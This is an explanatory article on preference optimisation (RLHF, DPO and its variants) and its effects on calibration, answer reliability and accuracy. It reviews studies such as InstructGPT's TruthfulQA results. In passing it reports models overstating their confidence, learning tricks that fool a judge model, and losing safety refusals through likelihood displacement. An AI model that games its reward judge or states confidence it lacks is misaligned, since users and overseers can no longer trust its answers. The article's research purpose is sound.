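# Preference optimisation after instruction tuning: effects on reliability, calibration and answer length

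## Training stages, reliability and calibration

Preference optimisation is a stage in training large language models, usually after a model has learned to follow instructions. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to make answers like the better ones more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to score answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs. Some researchers hold that the answers people prefer are also more often correct, while others hold that the training mostly teaches a model to sound confident and write at length. Researchers also disagree about how much of the overconfidence comes from the earlier instruction-tuning stage and whether further training can correct it.

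### From raw text to preferred answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. It writes by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Every stage of training changes these probabilities, but the data differ between stages. The request "What is the capital of Australia? Answer in one sentence." can illustrate the differences.

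In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token in ordinary text, such as an encyclopedia entry on Canberra, a travel blog about Sydney or a quiz forum where somebody gets the capital wrong. The data contain hardly any requests addressed to a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, whose pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great many facts but continues text instead of answering it. It might well follow a question about Australia's capital with one about New Zealand's.

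Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches the model to answer requests. Each training example pairs a request with a good answer, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now it predicts the tokens of that answer. For the smaller Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million examples, two thirds of them maths or code. Other language models wrote most of the answers.

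In preference optimisation, each request comes with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. The chosen answer might be the sentence about Canberra and the rejected one "Sydney is the capital of Australia", but a pair can also contain two correct answers, one of them friendlier or fuller, or two wrong ones. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown. The data reflect correctness only as far as whoever compared the answers noticed it and cared about it. Human raters often mark their preference on a scale with several degrees, which developers usually reduce to better or worse. Some pairs involve no rater. For the same reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the rejected one from a model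 with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model generally writes the better answer.

Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Each training example contains a request and a way to check the reply, but no answer to imitate. For the question about Australia, a program could look for "Canberra" and count the sentences. The model writes its own answers and earns a reward for those that pass. In Olmo 3, the checkers compare mathematical results with a reference, run code against test cases and test whether a reply obeys its constraints. However, about a fifth of the prompts at this stage are general chat, for which another language model grades replies from 0 to 1, so some rewards still depend on taste.

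The choice and order of training stages vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, puts the checkable rewards first and the softer, judge-scored ones later, so that the model has less time to learn tricks that fool the judge. A finished model may therefore have had its preference training in the middle, at the end or not at all, which makes it harder to attribute a trait to one stage.

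### What a user can depend on

Reliability is how far a user can depend on a model. Accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly, is only part of it. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets the other 40 wrong, while the second gets 10 wrong and answers "I don't know" to 30. They are equally accurate, but most people would rather consult the second about their medication because it gives fewer wrong answers.

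Most benchmarks do not capture the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, relay an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that when a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, guessing always gives a higher expected score than abstaining. Penalising errors changes this incentive. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, let models pass on questions and scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −2 and a pass as 0. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds two thirds. To score well, it therefore needs some usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Under this rule, the first model in the example scores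 −20 and the second +40.

Reliability also includes following the user's instructions. If a user asks for the capital of Australia in one sentence, the answer "Canberra. It replaced Melbourne as the seat of government in 1927." is accurate but breaks the instruction. Lambert and colleagues trained their models on requests with constraints that can be checked, such as a demand for exactly three paragraphs. A model can get better at following such constraints without any change in its knowledge, so a gain in one part of reliability is not evidence of a gain in the others.

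### Three readings of confidence

Studies of overconfidence do not all measure the same quantity. *Token confidence* comes from the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens already written. For a question $x$ and an answer of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, that is

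$$P(w_1 \mid x) \cdot P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \cdots P(w_n \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}).$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers very small values, so researchers often take the *n*-th root, where *n* is the number of tokens, to get the geometric mean per token. Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice tests because the model's confidence in option B is the probability it assigns to the letter B. Open questions are harder because the model divides its probability among answers that mean the same thing, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

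*Sampling confidence* avoids that problem. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put a question to a model many times, use a second model to reduce each reply to its meaning, and calculate the share of replies with the most common meaning. If seven out of ten replies say Canberra, two say Sydney and one says Melbourne, the sampling confidence in Canberra is 0.7.

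*Stated confidence* is how sure the model says it is when asked, in words or as a number. It is the least direct of the three and probably the most consequential. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, users see the text but not the underlying probabilities, so they act on what the text expresses.

The three measures can disagree for the same model on the same questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated with token confidence on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, where the main instruction-tuned models in the study got between 16% and 29% right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token confidence, so the token probabilities showed considerable uncertainty that the written answers left out. Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence barely correlated with sampling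 agreement or with signals from inside the network (0.086, where 1 is perfect correlation). Nearly nine in ten of the numerical ratings they collected were 90 or higher out of 100, yet in more than a quarter of those cases the same model declined to answer the same question when wrong answers lost points. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the stated confidence of larger models may reflect their uncertainty better.

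Token confidence has its own weakness because it depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

### Calibration, discrimination and scoring

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The model is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are. Formally, calibration means that P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p*. It is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong.

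To measure it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and work out the accuracy in each. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a *reliability diagram*. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and overconfidence shows up as points below it. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

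$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* the number of bins, |*B*<sub>m</sub>| the number of answers in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. A perfect score is zero. The result varies somewhat with the number of bins, and a low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence values are useful. A model that is right 60% of the time can get an ECE of zero by assigning 60% confidence to every answer, but this doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check.

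*Discrimination* is the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every confidence score would leave it unchanged. It also depends on how confidence is measured. In Kim and Kang's tests, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token confidence scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence therefore did better or worse than token confidence on the same answers, depending on the prompt used for token confidence.

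The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model reports *q*. The expected score is 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*², which is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where it equals 0.24. Reporting 95% instead raises the expected score to 0.3625.

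Cross-entropy, the loss that pretraining minimises, is proper as well. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why base models are often well calibrated. If a model were 70% confident on a class of questions but right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from its most likely answers would lower its loss, and long training should find such easy improvements. A reward for passing a check is not proper. A model that gives Canberra a 70% chance and Sydney 30% gets the most reward by answering Canberra every time, which raises its sampling confidence to 100%.

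### A model that is always 95% sure

If a model answers 100 questions with 95% confidence each time and gets 60 right, all its answers fall in one bin and its ECE is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one. If further training brings it to 75 right at the same confidence, the ECE falls to 0.20 and the AUROC stays at 0.5. The table adds two models that get 60 right but report their confidence differently.

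| Confidence reported | Right out of 100 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 60 | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.50 |
| Always 95% | 75 | 0.20 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| Always 60% | 60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on 60 questions (48 right), 30% on 40 (12 right) | 60 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

ECE falls by almost half between the first row and the second because the model is wrong less often. Its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score has the same problem, since the second model scores better than the third, whose confidence matches its accuracy exactly. Only the confidence of the model in the last row helps a user decide which answers to check.

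Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that if a model's confidence is fixed above one half, both ECE and the Brier score improve as accuracy rises towards that confidence. For confidence *q* and accuracy *a*, where *a* is no higher than *q*, ECE is *q* − *a* and the Brier score is *a*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *a*)*q*². Across 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE in favour of the more accurate model, with a correlation of −0.67.

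One of their remedies is to reweight the stronger model's answers until its ratio of right to wrong answers matches the weaker model's. In the example, each of the 75 right answers would count 0.8 times and each of the 25 wrong ones 1.6 times, which returns the ECE to 0.35. Another is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. With such controls, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse calibrated.

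Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and models that reason at length with models that do not. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the same arithmetic applies to one model before and after preference optimisation. If the model's accuracy rose and its ECE fell, its confidence may not have changed. If its ECE rose while its accuracy on the same questions held steady, its confidence must have changed.

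## How preference optimisation works

RLHF and DPO both use comparisons between answers to change the probability that a model gives each answer. The two methods work differently but in theory produce the same model. Neither one's training objective includes a term for correctness.

### From comparisons to rewards

Raters often disagree, so learning from comparisons requires some assumption about how often one answer beats another. Most methods use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, each answer *y* to a request *x* has a score *r*(*x*, *y*), its reward. If two answers to the same request have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first depends only on the difference between them:

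$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%.

Nobody can observe these rewards, so RLHF estimates them with a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design: a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the training loss is

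$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point lower. If 80% of raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", the average loss is lowest when the reward for "Canberra" is 1.39 higher, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. This loss is a cross-entropy and therefore a proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions of which answer a rater will pick. A model can make those predictions well without being able to identify the correct answer.

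The loss also does not determine the absolute level of the rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a request does not change the differences between those rewards, so the loss stays the same.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

In the second half of RLHF, developers train the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model, which is normally the instruction-tuned model it started as. If π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to request *x*, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the same for the reference model, the objective is

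$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a reward model is only accurate on answers like those it was trained on, and that without a penalty the language model might settle on a single high-scoring answer to each request.

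Developers usually optimise this objective with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the penalty from each score. PPO then makes answers that scored well more likely, and limits how much each update can change the model.

The best possible result has an exact formula. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the proof. Dividing the objective by β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

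$$-\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). Over all answers these products add up to some number *Z*(*x*), usually not 1, so dividing them by *Z*(*x*) turns them into proper probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

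The divided objective equals log *Z*(*x*) − KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change *Z*(*x*). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

Suppose a reference model names Canberra as Australia's capital 60% of the time, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. The reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the others, and β = 0.5. Multiplying Canberra's probability by e², or 7.39, gives 4.43, while the other two stay at 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing by the total of 4.83 gives new probabilities of 0.92 for Canberra, 0.06 for Sydney and 0.02 for Melbourne. The objective is now 0.79, compared with 0.60 for an unchanged model and 0.74 for one that always answers Canberra.

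| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| β = 5 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| β = 0.1 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

A reward advantage of 1 means that 73% of raters would pick Canberra over Sydney, but at β = 0.5 the model answers Canberra 92% of the time. It still answers Sydney three times as often as Melbourne because their rewards are equal.

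The formula also applies to wrong answers. If raters favoured Sydney by the same margin, Sydney would rise from 0.30 to 0.76 and Canberra would fall to 0.21. An answer the reference model gives once in a million times needs an advantage of about 7 at β = 0.5 to reach even odds, so preference optimisation mostly redistributes probability among answers the model already gives fairly often.

### From the optimum to DPO

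RLHF needs a separate reward model and a great deal of freshly written text. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of an answer is β times the log of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the request. That last term is a problem by itself, since *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every text the model could write. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* and fitting it to the comparisons, just as one would fit a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

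$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The expression in the brackets is the *margin*. At the start of training both models are the same, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. At the optimum in the Canberra example, the term for the chosen answer is 0.5 × log(0.917/0.6) = 0.21 and the term for the rejected one is 0.5 × log(0.062/0.3) = −0.79. The margin is the difference between them, 1, which equals Canberra's reward advantage.

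Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight of σ(−margin). A pair that the model orders correctly by a margin of 1 has a weight of 0.27, and a pair that it orders wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 0.73. The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so pairs that the model already orders correctly still affect training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

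Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when the reward model fits the comparisons as well as possible. This assumes that the comparisons cover all possible answers, which no real dataset does. Rafailov and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference model. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, used as the judge, chose DPO's version over a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. None of the trained models had more than 6 billion parameters. In *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, Lambert says that DPO's best possible performance is slightly below that of reinforcement learning, because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers while PPO keeps generating new ones.

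### How the chosen answer can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so very different models can have the same loss. Suppose the data for the Australian question contain a single comparison, with Canberra chosen over Sydney. With β = 0.5, both trained models below have a margin of 1.

| | Canberra (chosen) | Sydney (rejected) | Melbourne (not compared) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
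| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| RLHF optimum | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Alternative | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

In the last row, Canberra has lost half its probability, but Sydney has lost far more, and the lost probability has gone to a city that was not in any of the comparisons. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement*, in which the training loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers both fall.

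In their simplest experiment, models gave one-word answers to whether they agreed with a statement. After instruction tuning, the researchers trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely were variants such as lower-case "yes", which would make no difference to a user.

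A small sketch shows how "Yes" can benefit. A language model stores a list of numbers for each word and scores the word by multiplying this list with the list that describes its current internal state, item by item, and adding up the products. Suppose there were only two numbers per word, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (2, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). To raise "No" relative to "Never", training moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, −1). A step of that size lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened as intended, but "Yes" is the only word that gained. (Real training also changes the words' own numbers, which offsets part of the effect.)

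Displacement is stronger when the two answers are more alike to the model. Razin and colleagues scored this similarity using the model's internal representations and tested the score on UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons that an AI model labelled. Training on the pairs with the highest scores made the chosen answers much less probable, while training on those with the lowest scores made them more probable. The number of characters two answers shared did not predict the outcome.

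Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that the model had written itself and marking refusals as better. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall. Adding an instruction-tuning term to the loss, to reward a high probability for the chosen answer, also prevented it, but refusals rose less than with filtering. A reversal this large probably requires similarly narrow data. The researchers note that DPO has a good record in general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

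Answers that begin alike cause a related problem, which *TAB-PO* (2026) analyses for structured output such as database records. In the pair "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five words have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the margin. DPO then trains only the last word, and the loss does not keep the probability of the other words from drifting.

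Instruction tuning fits the probability of an answer, whereas DPO fits the probability that raters prefer one answer to another. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses this difference to explain why DPO can disturb token confidence. In the table above, the two trained models make identical predictions about raters' preferences, yet one gives Canberra three times the probability that the other does.

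### Four changes to the loss

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the DPO loss, including IPO, KTO, SimPO and Cal-DPO, which each address a different weakness. Let *a* = log(π(*y* | *x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*)) be the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, with $a_w$ for the chosen answer and $a_l$ for the rejected one. The DPO loss is then −log σ(β($a_w$ − $a_l$)).

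**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) limits how far apart training can push two answers. If every rater prefers Canberra to Sydney, the Bradley–Terry model can only fit the data with an infinite difference in reward, and the best model under DPO never says Sydney, however large β is. Real datasets often contain just one verdict per pair, which looks like a unanimous one even if a fifth of raters would have disagreed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this because its reward models fit the data imperfectly and keep the differences finite. Their IPO loss sets a finite target instead:

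$$\left(a_w - a_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Suppose two answers start at 50% each and raters always prefer the first. DPO pushes the first answer's probability towards 100% for any β, while IPO stops at 73% for β = 0.5 and at 62% for β = 1. The penalty works as intended here, but the IPO paper's experiments cover only toy problems with three or four possible answers. IPO also constrains only the difference between the answers, and Razin and colleagues found displacement with it too.

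**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. These are easier to collect, for example from thumbs-up buttons. The method borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Here the reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. The training objective is to maximise σ(β(*a* − $z_0$)) for good answers and σ(β($z_0$ − *a*)) for bad ones, with adjustable weights for the two groups. If the model makes good answers more probable in some crude way, $z_0$ also rises, so the objective improves little.

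The logistic function is flat at both ends, so answers whose probability has already risen or fallen a lot have almost no effect on KTO training. This reduces the influence of mislabelled examples, but it may also keep the model from learning difficult ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on data with 90% of the good answers removed still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. Replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score on a set of school-level maths problems from 40.0% to 53.5%.

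**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, start from the fact that DPO compares each answer with its own starting point. A chosen answer can therefore improve on its starting point and still be less probable than the rejected one. In their experiments with DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains that average directly:

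$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer, and γ is the target gap. Dividing by |*y*| also weakens the loss's tendency to favour longer answers. The average log-probability is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, one of the standard measures of token confidence. SimPO therefore trains the model to have higher token confidence in the answers that raters prefer. With β = 2 and γ = 1, values in the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, the target is a geometric mean 1.65 times as high for the chosen answer as for the rejected one. SimPO has no penalty to keep the model near its starting point, so it relies on small training steps and varied data.

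Meng and colleagues tested the methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to everyday requests. For the two Mistral models they tried, SimPO scored higher than DPO, which scored higher than IPO and KTO. KTO's advantage in maths evidently does not carry over to every task. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

**Cal-DPO** (calibrated DPO) deals with displacement. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two terms that give each answer a target of its own:

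$$-\log \sigma(a_w - a_l) + \left(a_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(a_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.5, the chosen answer should become 2.7 times as probable as before and the rejected one about a third as probable. An answer that starts at 60% cannot rise that much, but a typical long answer can, because it starts with a tiny probability. The added terms distinguish the two trained models in the earlier table, coming to 0.66 for the model that answers Canberra 92% of the time and 5.73 for the one that mostly answers Melbourne. In training on UltraFeedback, DPO made the chosen answers less probable than at the start, while Cal-DPO made them more probable.

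Cal-DPO calibrates the size of the rewards implied by the model's probabilities. Xiao and colleagues state explicitly that this differs from matching confidence to the chance of being correct. If raters preferred an answer that wrongly named Sydney as Australia's capital, Cal-DPO would give it a higher target reward than the answer they rejected.

### Preference data and recent pipelines

The *Tülu 3* paper traces the standard recipe of instruction tuning followed by preference training to OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022). Tülu 3 uses DPO for the second step and adds RLVR as a third. Olmo 3 follows the same order for both its Instruct models and its Think models, which reason before answering.

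Instruction tuning comes first partly because DPO works badly without it. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO straight after pretraining tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. The larger Llama models in their study, with 13 and 30 billion parameters, could skip instruction tuning and go straight to KTO without losing quality.

Human raters now supply little of the data in open pipelines. According to Lambert, most DPO training uses comparisons labelled by a strong language model. Meng and colleagues used a typical procedure for some of their models. The model to be trained wrote five answers to each request, a small ranking model scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. Work on Tülu 3 indicated that including some of the model's own answers helps, since training then affects wording the model would use.

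Olmo 3 was trained on pairs of answers, one from a large model and one from a small model. Lambert connects this approach to the "delta learning" hypothesis, which holds that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than which models wrote them. Such pairs are easy to produce in large numbers. However, if the large model gets a question wrong and the small one gets it right, the pair teaches the model being trained to prefer the wrong answer.

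Lambert lists several other uses of DPO from 2025. SmolLM 3's training, like Olmo 3's, applies DPO to written-out reasoning after instruction tuning. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a version of DPO that adjusts for length, using answers partly generated by the model being trained, and finished with RLVR. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 with a combination of DPO and a method that learns from single good or bad answers. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. If he is right, findings about DPO in open models may not apply to the strongest commercial systems, whose developers publish much less about their training.

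The developers of the open pipelines release the model after each stage, so others can measure what each stage changed. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested Olmo 3 models from different stages on choices between gambles and found no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR on how they weighed risks. Repeating the training is harder. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran instruction tuning, DPO and two rounds of RLVR for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with the developers' scripts. But the logged settings of the original RLVR runs were not public, and the learning rates in those runs' names differed from the rate in the published commands.

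## The case that preference optimisation makes models more reliable

Supporters of preference optimisation argue that it gets a model to use knowledge it already has. A base model's training text contains the right answers to many questions alongside popular wrong ones, and the model tends to repeat whichever fits the text so far. Instruction tuning adds examples of good answers but never marks an answer as bad. Preference comparisons do, so they can teach a model to avoid bad answers it tends to give. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that introduced the InstructGPT models, describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts alone rarely brought out. The company reasoned that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new.

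The formula for the RLHF optimum gives this argument some support. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time, and raters prefer a right answer to a wrong one in only 60% of comparisons. At β = 0.5, the trained model's accuracy would rise to 77%. Raters therefore don't have to be experts for accuracy to rise, but they must prefer right answers more often than wrong ones. If they picked the wrong answer in 55% of comparisons, accuracy would fall to 50%.

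Testing the argument requires comparing the preference-optimised model with the instruction-tuned model it started from. A comparison with the base model would mix the effects of instruction tuning with those of preference optimisation.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for instruction tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts for the reward model. The researchers then used PPO to train the language models on another 31,000 prompts. For the version called InstructGPT, they also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the PPO stage to protect skills that PPO alone had damaged.

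On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. InstructGPT also won 73.4% of comparisons with the largest instruction-tuned model. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences to those who had, so the models had not just learned the tastes of the people who had produced it. But the training optimised for winning such comparisons, and a model can win more of them without being right more often.

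TruthfulQA is a more direct test. It has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. Automatic graders judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the two scores together separate right answers, non-answers and false ones. The table shows percentages for the 175-billion-parameter models. The plain prompt contained six sample questions with answers. The cautious prompt added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

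| Prompt | Model | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | GPT-3 | 25.1 | 3.3 | 71.6 |
| Plain | Instruction-tuned | 27.1 | 24.4 | 48.5 |
| Plain | PPO | 75.2 | 0.3 | 24.5 |
| Plain | InstructGPT (PPO with pretraining text) | 68.9 | 2.3 | 28.8 |
| Cautious | GPT-3 | 24.2 | 19.6 | 56.2 |
| Cautious | Instruction-tuned | 20.6 | 64.6 | 14.8 |
| Cautious | PPO | 58.8 | 35.6 | 5.6 |
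| Cautious | InstructGPT (PPO with pretraining text) | 31.5 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

With the plain prompt, instruction tuning reduced false answers mostly by replacing them with non-answers, and the share of right answers hardly changed. PPO then nearly tripled the share of right answers and halved the share of false ones. With 1 point for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, the instruction-tuned model would score about −70 per 100 questions and the PPO model +26. This is probably the study's best evidence that preference optimisation improves reliability, because it measures whether answers are true and compares the model before and after preference optimisation.

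The results were more mixed with the cautious prompt. The PPO model gave false answers to fewer than 6% of the questions, but InstructGPT did so for 39%, compared with 15% for the instruction-tuned model. Adding pretraining text seems to have made the model much less likely to hold back when told to. The results also depended on model size. At 1.3 billion parameters, with the plain prompt, InstructGPT gave true answers slightly less often than either GPT-3 or the instruction-tuned model.

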